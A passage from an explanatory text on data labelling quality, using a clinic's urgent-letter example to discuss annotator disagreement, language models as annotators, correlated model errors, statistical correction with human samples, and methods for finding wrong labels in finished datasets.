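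The other objection, that many uses need one decision, doesn't rule out soft labels. The clinics must decide whether to pull out a letter, but they do so after the model has run, so they don't necessarily need a single label for training. Suppose four of ten doctors consider a letter urgent. The majority label is "not urgent", so training pushes the output towards 0. With a soft label of 0.4, the output stays near 0.4, and if the clinics have set their cut-off at 0.3, a nurse sees the letter. Soft labels from doctors would therefore serve the clinics well wherever the rule leaves real room for judgement.

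When an organisation has to issue one ruling, Xu and colleagues suggest copying courts, which decide by majority but publish the dissenting opinions. The clinics could record dissent in a log like the one Alim and colleagues kept for disputed comments.

### Telling an error from a real difference

The argument would be easier to settle if a team could tell which disagreements were errors. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried asking the annotators in *VariErr NLI*. Four people labelled 500 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first made the second true, false or neither, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, each judged all the reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it rejected their own reasons.

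By this test, 129 of the 878 different labels (15%) were errors. The remaining pairs still had 1.5 labels on average, so much of the disagreement remained. The researchers had chosen pairs that earlier annotators disputed, so neither figure would hold for ordinary data. The first round took each person about 26 hours and the second about 15.

One pair of sentences shows the limits of the test. In the first, newspaper inserts might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and in the second they can cost as much as $5. One annotator misread the cents as dollars, labelled the second sentence true, and later withdrew the label. Another labelled it false and also withdrew the label, although two of the other three annotators found the reason given for it sensible. The researchers' definition counts this second label as an error, but the annotator may simply have given way after reading the others'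 reasons. The test would also miss a real error if a stubborn annotator defended it.

Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025), in *EVADE*, tested whether removing these errors improves the training data. They trained small models on the labels and compared the predictions with the answers of 100 crowdworkers per pair. Removing the labels that annotators had withdrawn worsened the fit, raising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 0.17 to 0.25. When language models picked the labels to remove, F1 improved but the divergence usually rose slightly. One reason may be that removal leaves more pairs with a single label, which trains the model to be more certain. The crowdworkers' answers also contain errors, so a dataset with fewer errors won't necessarily match them better.

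### Disagreement over chatbot answers

Developers train chatbots partly on *preference judgements*. People compare two answers to the same request, and a *reward model* learns to predict which one they prefer. Training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with a high predicted reward. Most public datasets of this kind keep one preferred answer per pair.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual judgements behind two preference datasets. In MultiPref, where four annotators judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers, annotators preferred different answers in 39% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, where three to five annotators judged each of 12,000 pairs, they did so in 24%. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with the most disagreement.

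These rates alone don't prove that tastes differ. If four annotators each pick the wrong answer 10% of the time, they will differ on 34% of pairs even when one answer is clearly better. Zhang and colleagues' stricter count is harder to explain by mistakes, because it includes only pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other. Those pairs made up 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. The researchers also read samples of the pairs that divided annotators. Differences over length played a part in 38% of the sampled pairs from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2. Errors in an answer, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24% respectively.

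A reward model trained on combined scores loses most of the information about disagreement. On HelpSteer2, such a model predicted a gap of 1.57 points between the two answers when annotators agreed and 1.34 when they were strongly opposed. A chatbot trained on it gets nearly as much reward for an answer that pleases one side of a divided public as for one that everyone prefers. Zhang and colleagues were better able to identify the divided pairs with a model that predicts a spread of rewards for each answer instead of a single number.

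Choosing one winner can also discard answers that most people would accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to judge whether each of three answers to a request was acceptable. Three people judged each request. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. For 85 of the 107 requests (79%), at least two of the three answers had majority support.

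That figure is less striking than it looks, because the participants accepted 65% of all answers, and people ticking 65% of answers at random would produce two or more majority-supported answers for about 80% of requests. The study does show that choosing one winner per request can exaggerate small differences in support. The first answer won 57 requests and the third only 14, although majorities accepted the first for 79 requests and the third for 73. The second answer had more acceptances in total than the first but won only 36 requests, so the first answer's lead probably comes from how the researchers broke ties.

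Annotators don't always agree with themselves either. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that individual annotators gave to closely similar requests and answers in two preference datasets. The typical annotator routinely gave scores that differed by 15 points or more. Some of these gaps may be reasonable, since the requests and answers weren't identical. Having annotators score identical pairs twice would show how often they contradict themselves.

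## Using language models as annotators

The clinics could use a language model instead of annotators to label all 10,000 letters, for far less than 333 hours of reading would cost. People would still have to write the rule and label a sample to check the model against. The sample matters because models make different kinds of mistakes from people, and those mistakes are harder to notice.

### From guideline to prompt

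A *prompt* is the text someone gives a language model, and in labelling it replaces the guideline. The prompts in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* assigned the model a role, described the topic and data, defined the categories, gave classification rules and label wording, and told the model to reason step by step. Once the rules were clear, techniques such as assigning a role made little difference. The clinics could therefore paste version 3 of their rule into a prompt almost unchanged. Gaps in the rule, such as the missing word "current", would mislead the model just as they would mislead a careful clerk.

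Some teams label everything with one model, while others take a vote among several or use another model to settle disagreements. People then usually check part of the output. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites Ahmed and colleagues, who found that models could replace 9–33% of manual labelling in software engineering without significantly changing agreement, if the items people saw were chosen using the model's confidence. Models can also save time when people check every label. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), having people verify a model's labels cut annotation time by about 65%. Part of such a saving may come from people approving labels too readily, as in the driving projects.

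### How often models match people

Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) reported that ChatGPT matched reference labels more often than crowd workers did. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reviewed 93 papers on using language models to label data in social science. Of these, 85 recommended the practice, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 did not discuss checking the model's labels.

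By 2026 the evidence was stronger. *Observational Equivalence* gave 13 models and three PhD students the same instructions for labelling 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the students agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with the students. In the other seven studies, the students' alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas of 0.29 to 0.44 with them. Crowd workers, who labelled smaller samples, agreed with the students much less than the models did.

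The students were the researchers. They had no training, pilot or discussion, and they worked from instructions that a language model had helped to draft from the published articles. The results show that recent models do about as well as capable people reading an unfamiliar guideline for the first time, but not how models compare with a trained team.

*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* held models to a higher standard, because its annotators were professionals who had taken part in a pilot. It tested models on 1,000 items from each of seven datasets and counted a model's label as correct if at least two of the item's five annotators had chosen it.

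| Task | People | Model with a plain prompt | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging medical privacy (2 classes) | 93.9% | 91.8% | 93.5% |
| Sorting billing cases (31 classes) | 94.7% | 79.8% | 92.6% |
| Sorting shop images (24 classes) | 83.5% | 40.2% | 60.8% |
| Extracting medical terms | 82.8% | 16.1% | 35.9% |
| Average of all seven tasks | 88.9% | 59.9% | 74.7% |

In the best system, three copies of a model label each item and a fourth decides the final label. The researchers refined its prompts on 200 human-labelled items per task. For the four text datasets, this cost $101 on average, enough to buy about 1,300 human labels at the project's rates, so human annotators would have been cheaper for a small dataset.

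The scoring favours people, because a person's label counts if any of the other four gave it, whereas a model's label has to match two of the five. A sixth person would therefore also score below 88.9%. The project's other measure favours the models, because it adds the model to the five people and calculates kappa for all six, and ten of the 15 pairs contain only people. On this measure, the model with a plain prompt was seven points behind the people (0.57 against 0.64), compared with 29 points on the first. The models were open-weight ones from 2025, and stronger ones would probably narrow the gap.

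Results also vary by task. On the Mandarin transcripts, the best model's agreement with people was 0.794, compared with 0.872 between people. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites a study in which people marking translation errors consistently agreed more with one another than with models. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) found that neither human nor model labels of evaluative language were reliable enough to train on.

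A team can test a model on its own task with a small amount of labelling, using the *alternative annotator test*. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) used it with three people, who each labelled 50 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well that person and the model match the other two, with an allowance for the model because it costs less. The model passes if it does as well as at least half of the people. The clinics would need about five hours of reading, but 50 random letters would include only about five urgent ones, too few to estimate how many the model misses. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* notes that the test is also unreliable when the people agree poorly with each other.

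Another problem is that the clinics may not be allowed to send patient letters to an outside company. Running a model on their own computers avoids this. In the Mandarin project, a small local model reached only moderate agreement and was slower and more expensive to use, but *Observational Equivalence* found recent medium-sized open models about as good as the commercial ones. Because these results differ, the clinics would have to test the model they can run.

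### The same mistake every time

Two matching runs of a language model are poor evidence that a label is right, because the model will probably repeat its mistakes. A model that mistakes a treated chest pain for a current one may do so in every such letter. A tired human annotator misses the haemoglobin result on page two of only some letters, and a second annotator catches most of the missed results. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that combining several answers from one model brought only modest gains, because the answers hardly varied.

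Different models also share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

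Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If k models make errors with an average correlation of r, their labels are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes. Nine models from seven companies labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, and Kohli compared their labels with the majority label of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise the total above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

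The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent voters with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Weighting the models by their error rates, as Dawid and Skene's method does, closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs but were wrong on 9% of them. Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so the human majority label was sometimes doubtful. A panel should make fewer errors on the clinics' letters if the labelling rule is clear.

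Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models were also worth only about two votes on similar tasks. In panels of five or seven models, replacing one or two of the strongest with weaker, less similar ones raised accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. In *Observational Equivalence*, the 13 models disagreed about three times as much on texts that divided the students as on texts that didn't. The researchers recommend that people read the texts on which models disagree and use them to improve the guideline. Clearer instructions for one study raised agreement among the students from an alpha of 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed better with the students. The clinics could run three models and send every disputed letter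 to a doctor, but this would miss the letters that all three got wrong in the same way.

### Wrong conclusions from model labels

People also use labels to answer questions about the data. Suppose two practices each send the clinics 5,000 letters, and 10% of each practice's letters are urgent. Practice B's letter template lists old test results, which the model treats as current. The model therefore marks 18% of B's letters urgent, compared with 10% of A's, and the clinics wrongly conclude that B's patients are sicker. Labelling more letters would make the false difference look more certain without correcting it.

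Baumann and colleagues measured how often the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong conclusion. They call this *LLM hacking*, by analogy with *p-hacking*, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a significant result. They collected 13 million labels from 18 models for 37 labelling tasks. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones, first with human labels and then with each model's labels.

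Labels from the best models led to a different conclusion from the human labels in about 31% of cases. For the smallest models the figure was about half, close to the 53% for random labels. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference that was absent from the human labels 26% of the time. When the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels missed it 32% of the time and reversed it 4% of the time. Even labels with an F1 of 0.96 on one task led to the wrong conclusion 16% of the time.

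A researcher who wants a particular result can probably get it by trying different models and prompts. Baumann and colleagues found that for 94% of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. They recommend registering the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried.

The 31% probably overstates the models' contribution, because results close to the cut-off for significance changed most often, and a second set of human labels would also change some of those. The models were no newer than 2025, and better ones should make fewer errors. But even a very accurate model can make shared, patterned errors like the one at practice B.

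### Correcting a count with a human-labelled sample

If a team needs only a total or an average, it can estimate the model's average error on a random sample labelled by people and subtract it from the model's estimate. This is called *prediction-powered inference*. Suppose the clinics want to know what share of their letters is urgent. The model marks 14% of the 10,000 letters urgent. Annotators label 500 letters chosen at random. In this sample, the model missed 10 urgent letters and wrongly marked 30 others urgent, so it overcounted by 20 letters, or 4% of the sample. The corrected estimate is 14% − 4% = 10%.

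*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) gives the precision of such an estimate:

standard error = √(variance of the model's errors / n + variance of the model's labels / N)

Here n is 500 and N is 10,000. Each false alarm counts as +1, each missed letter as −1 and each correct label as 0, so the variance of the errors is 40/500 − 0.04² = 0.0784. The variance of the model's labels is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204. The standard error is √(0.0784/500 + 0.1204/10,000) = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

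The 500 human labels alone would have given nearly the same answer. Annotators marked 50 of those letters as urgent, which is also 10%, with a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9/500), or 1.34 points. Matching the precision of the corrected estimate without the model would take 533 human labels. The model's 10,000 labels therefore saved annotators from labelling 33 more letters, or about an hour of reading.

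The model is right on 92% of the letters, only slightly better than the 90% for marking everything "not urgent". With this share of urgent letters, and equal numbers of misses and false alarms, a model has to be wrong on fewer than about 8.5% of letters to improve on the human labels at all. The gain grows quickly below that:

| Model's errors on the 500 letters | Standard error | Human labels needed for the same precision |
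|---|---|---|
| 20 missed, 40 false alarms | 1.58 points | 362 |
| 10 missed, 30 false alarms | 1.30 points | 533 |
| 10 missed, 10 false alarms | 0.94 points | 1,011 |
| 5 missed, 5 false alarms | 0.70 points | 1,837 |

In the top row, adding the model's labels makes the estimate worse than using the 500 human labels alone. A tuned version of the method reduces this risk by multiplying the model's labels by a weight, usually between 0 and 1, wherever they appear in the calculation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the model is biased. For the clinics' model, with 10 misses and 30 false alarms, the best weight is about 0.5. It lowers the standard error to 1.05 points, the same as 810 human labels alone would give.

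*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for the tuned version. The number of human labels needed falls by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. For the clinics R² is 0.40, so about 300 human labels would be needed instead of 500. That saves nearly seven hours of reading, worth about $160 at $24 an hour or $2,000 at $300. The method therefore pays off mainly when labels come from expensive experts or when the model is much more accurate than this one.

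The tuned version also has limits. *No Free Lunch* (2025) points out that it uses the same human labels to set the weight and to estimate the answer, so a small sample can produce a poor weight. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), it brought only a marginal gain when applied to people's preferences between pairs of answers, which the models' preferences matched only weakly. Baumann and colleagues tested two related corrections, which reduced false findings but missed many more real differences than uncorrected labels did. In their tests, using 1,000 human labels alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any approach that included model labels.

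If the rule doesn't determine whether some letters are urgent, no correction can give a single figure for the share of urgent letters. *Observational Equivalence* suggests reporting a range instead. If 900 of 10,000 letters are clearly urgent and 300 are ambiguous, the share is between 9% and 12%.

The correction also applies only to the total. If the sample is typical, about 600 false alarms and 200 missed urgent letters remain among the 10,000 labels, and a model trained on those labels would learn from the errors.

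### Annotators who use a chatbot

All these checks assume that the human labels come from humans. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to summarise abstracts of scientific papers. They used keystroke data and a program trained to recognise machine-written summaries to estimate that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

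*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) repeated the task with 168 workers on Prolific, a similar site for researchers. The program classified 55% of the summaries as machine-written when the worker had pasted text, but only 9% when the worker hadn't. The program had no data on pasting, so the gap suggests it works reasonably well. Since 53% of workers had pasted text, the figures imply about a third of the summaries were machine-written.

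For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid crowd workers for written answers, 44 had noticed chatbot use. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed it, so less experienced researchers may have missed some cases. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and suspiciously fast work. Only five of the 44 used detection software, which is unreliable. Warnings were the most common precaution, and about a third of those who took precautions disabled copying and pasting. These steps make cheating harder but don't prevent it. Many researchers rejected suspect work, which probably left some honest workers unpaid.

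All of this evidence concerns written text, and none of these studies measured how often annotators ask a chatbot to choose a label. A label such as "urgent" has no writing style that could reveal a chatbot's involvement, so the remaining clues are speed, pasting and an unusually close match with a popular model's labels.

When annotators use chatbots, their labels become a less reliable check on a model. If the annotators of a random third of the 500 letters had copied the model's labels, its overcount would appear to be 2.7 points instead of 4, and the clinics' corrected estimate would be 11.3%. The model would also seem to agree with people more than it does.

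Replacing human annotators with a model does the most damage when the team wants to measure people's own judgement, as when the clinics ask patients whether a letter is frightening. The team would get a model's guess at what patients feel, probably with less variety than real answers. Such guesses have some value: in *From Fallback to Frontline*, one model's estimate of a group's view was about as accurate as the average of three to five people's labels. Li and colleagues found that the votes of 32 models matched the spread of human answers about as closely as the votes of two to four people did. But twenty patients would give the clinics better information, and without real patients the clinics could not tell whether the model's guess was accurate.

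### When a model may label alone

A language model may label records alone if a wrong label would do little harm, the model does about as well as trained annotators on a random human-labelled sample, and its errors don't cluster in one class or one group of records. Sorting old letters by medical specialty for an annual report would probably qualify. A clinic should repeat the check whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

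If individual labels matter, people should review some of them. In the clinics' example, the model marks 1,400 letters urgent, and annotators could read all of these in 47 hours and remove the 600 false alarms. The 200 urgent letters it missed are harder to find among the other 8,600. Doctors should read the letters on which several models disagree, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many urgent ones remain. Before any other review, a random sample of 500 from the 8,600 would contain about 12 missed letters. If too many remain, the clinics can tell the model to mark every doubtful letter urgent, which would give annotators more to read.

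Teams shouldn't use a model to label data when they want to know what people think, or when nobody can check a sample of the labels. If trained people can't agree under the guideline, the team should fix the guideline before giving it to a model. People should also set the gold labels and the test labels. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes.

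## Finding wrong labels in a finished dataset

Suppose the clinics now have a final label for each of their 10,000 letters, and 500 of those labels are wrong. Nobody knows which ones, and reading every letter again would take another 333 hours. The clinics can instead use a program to pick out suspicious labels and ask people to check only those. The main methods all compare the labels with the predictions of trained models. When a label and a prediction disagree, either one may be wrong, and the methods differ mostly in how they decide which.

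### Confident learning

The best-known method is *confident learning*, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) still calls it a staple of the field. It has three steps:

1. Split the letters into four equal parts. Train a model on three parts and use it to predict the labels of the fourth. Repeat until every letter has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
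2. For each class, take the letters that have that label and average the probability that the models gave to it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag a letter if the probability of another class reaches that class's threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, only the most probable one counts.

Suppose the threshold is 0.70 for "urgent" and 0.97 for "not urgent". One letter is labelled "not urgent", but the model gave it a 0.75 probability of being urgent. Confident learning flags this letter because 0.75 is above 0.70. Another letter labelled "not urgent" has a 0.60 probability of being urgent. A program that flagged every mismatch between the label and the model's prediction would flag this letter too, but confident learning does not, because 0.60 is less than the model usually gives to urgent letters.

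Separate thresholds for each class help when one class is rare. A model trained on few urgent letters may give even typical urgent letters only a 0.40 probability of being urgent. With a threshold of 0.40 for that class, the method would flag a letter labelled "not urgent" if the model gave it a 0.45 probability of being urgent, even though the model still predicts "not urgent".

The first step matters because a model can memorise wrong labels. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained image models on sets in which 8–58% of the labels were wrong. After 40 passes through the data, the models' predictions differed from the labels on at most 1.9% of the training examples, so the labels appeared to be almost entirely correct.

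Counting the flags for each pair of classes can also reveal a fault in the class list. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Northcutt and colleagues' method flagged 645 images labelled "projectile" as missiles and 433 labelled "missile" as projectiles. It also flagged 539 images labelled "tub" as bathtubs. These classes overlap, so more careful annotators could not have prevented the confusion.

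Northcutt and colleagues tested the method by changing 20% of the labels in a set of small photographs. Confident learning found 86–88% of the changed labels, and 67–70% of its flags were right. These errors suited the method because the chance of a wrong label depended only on the class, as the method assumes. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points out that real errors also depend on the example. A tired annotator at the clinics, for instance, mostly mislabels letters with the blood result on page two. When Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 flags on ImageNet's original labels, 58% were either wrong labels, images showing several objects, or cases of overlapping classes. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) also found that programs for checking the boxes drawn on images did worse on real errors than in earlier tests on artificial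 ones.

Li and colleagues avoid the extra training runs by examining the finished model. For each example, their program calculates which weights further training would change most. These weights are usually similar to those for other examples in its true class, even after the model has memorised a wrong label. The program then tries the label of the most similar other class and flags the example if the weights fit that class better. In 11 tests on images, 94% of its flags were right on average, compared with 85% for confident learning, but it flagged fewer of the errors. A wrong label ranked as more suspicious than a right one about 95% of the time for images but only 72% for text, so the method looks less promising for the clinics' letters.

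### Questions that better models get wrong

*Item response theory* is a method from exam research that estimates each candidate's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Stronger candidates normally do better on every question, so if they do worse than weaker ones on a particular question, the answer key may be wrong.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this to seven multiple-choice benchmarks (sets of test questions for comparing models), with 114 models as the candidates. The chance that a model's answer matches the label is:

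P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here c is the chance of a match for a very weak model, d is the chance for a very strong one, and a is how sharply the question separates the two. The method fits the formula to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flags the question if the second version explains the answers better. For a question with two options, average difficulty, c = 0.5 and a = 1, the two versions predict:

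| | Weak model (ability −2) matches the label | Strong model (ability 2) matches the label |
|---|---|---|
| d = 1, label probably right | 56% | 94% |
| d = 0, label suspect | 44% | 6% |

The method flagged 874 of the 19,164 questions tested. One flagged question asked about business etiquette in Japan, and the answer labelled as better said that women are expected to lead meetings there. Of the flagged questions, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Because there were far more unflagged questions, the method caught only just over half of all the mislabelled or subjective questions. Excluding subjective questions, 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabelled.

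The language model GPT-5.4 read other models' arguments for and against each label, then decided which questions were mislabelled. It was also one of the 114 models whose answers produced the flags, and it may share mistakes with the others. Removing it from the 114 hardly changed the ranking, but that doesn't rule out mistakes common to all the models. Land and Bikel also read the top flags and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes defended a label when "subjective" would have been more accurate.

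Some correct labels produce the same pattern of model answers as wrong ones. On a very hard question, weak models guess while strong ones may all choose the same plausible wrong answer. This probably explains why the method flagged six of 165 graduate-level science questions that experts had written and checked. Land and Bikel therefore call their flags "a review queue and not a relabeling".

The method also needs many models of different ability. Among its 100 most suspicious questions, again without the subjective ones, 98% were mislabelled when it used all 114 models, 85% when it used 15 and 71% when it used seven. With seven models, counting how many disagreed with the label did slightly better, at 75%. The clinics could probably run only a handful of models on their letters, so they may as well count disagreements instead.

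### Agreement between calibrated models

A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often it is right, so predictions it makes with 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. In *When Models Know When They Do Not Know Calibration, Cascading, and Cleaning*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) calibrated two strong image models and flagged an image when neither model's top prediction matched the label. They compared this method with confident learning on half of ImageNet's validation images.

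Both methods flagged more than 1,200 of the same images. The pair of models alone flagged another 994, and reviewers who checked a sample judged 66.5% of those flags correct. Confident learning alone flagged another 82, of which 53.7% were judged correct. Precision fell as the researchers included flags on which the two models were less confident, so a team can choose between a short, reliable list and a longer, less reliable one.

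The comparison probably favours the pair of models. Confident learning, as Hao and colleagues describe it, uses one model's probabilities, so some of the gain may come simply from having a second model. The reviewers also saw the old label next to the models' predictions, and they had instructions to count the label as wrong if they could see the object a model had named but couldn't judge the label. This makes both methods' flags more likely to be counted as correct, so the true precision of each may be lower.

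The clinics could look for wrong labels without having to train a model, by labelling the letters again with two language models that have never seen the existing labels and picking out the letters where both models give a different label. Some of these letters will have been labelled correctly to begin with, because language models make some of the same mistakes.

### Checking the flagged labels

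A flag is only a reason to read the letter again. The clinics should start with the most suspicious letters, in case the reviewers run out of time. Northcutt and colleagues score each flag by subtracting the highest probability of any other class from the probability of the current label, and rank the lowest scores first. The letter with a probability of 0.75 for "urgent" and 0.25 for its current label scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50.

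The reviewer should be someone other than the original annotator and should see neither the old label nor the model's prediction. A reviewer who knows that a program has flagged the label "not urgent" as possibly wrong may change it without reading carefully. As in the first round of labelling, "cannot tell" should be one of the choices.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) describes a check of flagged examples from ten datasets. Five paid workers reviewed each example checked and chose the old label, the predicted label, both or neither. The researchers counted the old label as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it, and on average this confirmed 51% of the flags checked.

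Reviewers should read some unflagged letters, chosen at random, so that they don't assume every label is doubtful and can see how many errors the program missed. Experts in the 2021 study found errors in 41% of the flagged ImageNet images they reviewed and in 16% of the unflagged ones. The program had left 89% of the images unflagged, so counting the errors among them raised the estimated share of wrong labels from 6% to about 20%.

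For each confirmed error, the team should ask which of Harvey and colleagues' five sources it came from. If a dozen letters about treated chest pain are wrongly labelled, the guideline probably needs a clearer rule. The clinics should then search all 10,000 letters for others about treated chest pain, because the program will have missed some of them.

In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) revised their labelling criteria throughout a two-year review of 400,000 scanned documents. Cheques, for example, made up 8.8% of the reviewed documents labelled "budget" and 3.8% of those labelled "invoice", so the researchers ruled that a cheque belongs under "budget".

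In a test set of questions, the question itself may need correcting. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (Zhang, 2026) revised a benchmark of 1,082 questions about long PDF documents and made 106 corrections, 38 of which changed the question but not the answer. One question asked for a company's "total debt", which could include or exclude leases. Rewording it to "all debt plus all lease liabilities" settled that but made it unclear whether to count $41 million of short-term borrowings that the company had disclosed only in a note. The final version names the balance sheet lines to add up.

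### What the check costs

Suppose the program flags 600 of the clinics' letters and half of those letters are mislabelled. Re-labelling all 600 takes 20 hours and corrects 300 of the 500 wrong labels, which lowers the error rate from 5% to 2%. Re-labelling 600 letters chosen at random would take as long and correct about 30.

This assumes that the reviewers are always right. If they mislabel 5% of the letters they read, they will leave 15 of the 300 errors in place and change 15 correct labels to wrong ones, so the error rate will be 2.3%.

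Reviewing 500 unflagged letters as a control takes another 17 hours. If the reviewers find 11 wrong labels among them (2.2%), that rate implies about 207 errors among the 9,400 unflagged letters. Adding the 300 already found gives an estimate of roughly 507 errors in the original dataset, with a 95% interval of about 390 to 630. The clinics can also use the control rate to decide when to stop, because the program is no longer helping once the next letters on the flagged list are mislabelled about as rarely as unflagged ones.

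### What the flags get wrong

Confident learning can flag hard examples whose labels are correct. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found that it flagged a photograph taken from a cockpit, with only part of the plane's nose in view. The label "airplane" was right, but the image looked unlike the others in its class. At the clinics, a correct label can be flagged for the same reason when a doctor describes an alarming symptom in an unusual way.

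**Automatic deletion.** Deleting all the flagged letters would save 20 hours of reading but lose 300 correct labels. If 150 of those letters are urgent ones with unusual wording, the clinics lose 15% of their urgent letters, and the model trains on fewer of the cases it already tends to get wrong. If the team also deletes flagged letters from the test set, the score will rise because the hardest letters are gone. Li and colleagues found that deleting flagged examples and retraining improved accuracy in every test with wrong labels. However, most of their image datasets had classes of about equal size, so they are poor evidence for a project with a rare class.

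The documents that Larson and Leach studied include pages containing only a notice that an image is not available online, and most of these are labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 models on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set. Any method that looks for mismatches between predictions and labels would flag only the 11 pages with a different label and suggest changing them to "advertisement" as well. The reviewers removed all 54. Larson and Leach conclude that automated methods could not establish the error rate in this dataset, because the errors were common and followed a pattern that the models learned.

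The same problem arises if a language model labelled the clinics' letters and a similar model checks them. Labels that confuse similar classes are also harder to find. In one set of photographs, Li and colleagues' program found 54% of the wrong labels that named a very different kind of object, but only 28% of those that named a similar one. The clinics' most doubtful letters lie close to the boundary between "urgent" and "not urgent", so many of their errors will probably be harder to find.

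Zhang found errors by checking questions that one system had answered confidently but got no marks for. This is an efficient way to find wrong answers in the key, but it misses questions on which the system made the same mistake as the key. The 106 corrections amount to about 10% of the questions, but Zhang says the benchmark's overall error rate "remains unmeasured" because nobody has audited a random sample. This method also favours the system used to find the errors, because correcting a question on which it scored zero can only raise its score.

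A random sample gives a better estimate, though it can still be slightly low. Larson and colleagues earlier sampled 16,000 documents and estimated that 8.1% had wrong labels, not counting documents that fit several categories. Checking every training document gave 9.0%, a larger difference than chance would explain. This may be because reviewers who read a whole category learn to recognise errors that look harmless in a single document.

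## What wrong training labels do to a model

No search finds every wrong label, so the clinics' model will train on some errors. The harm depends mostly on whether those errors follow a pattern. *Random label noise* means errors scattered by chance, such as a tired annotator's slips, and a model can often tolerate a lot of it. *Systematic label noise* means errors that follow a pattern a model can learn, such as those caused by one misread rule, and it can mislead the model even when very few labels are wrong.

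### The same letters with two kinds of error

The clinics' 8,000 training letters include 100 about chest pain that a hospital has already treated. These are not urgent under the guideline. Suppose the annotators give 20% of all letters the wrong label at random. About 20 of the 100 are then labelled "urgent" and 80 "not urgent". If the model can't tell the 100 letters apart, it gets the lowest total loss by giving each an output of about 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.5, it still correctly marks all of them "not urgent".

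If the annotators instead make no careless mistakes but believe that every letter mentioning chest pain is urgent, all 100 letters get the wrong label. The model then learns to output nearly 1 for them.

| | Random errors | Misread rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among the 8,000 letters | 1,600 | 100 |
| Treated chest-pain letters with the label "urgent" | 20 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| The same, with ten times as many letters | 200 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
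| Model's output for such a letter | About 0.20 | Nearly 1 |

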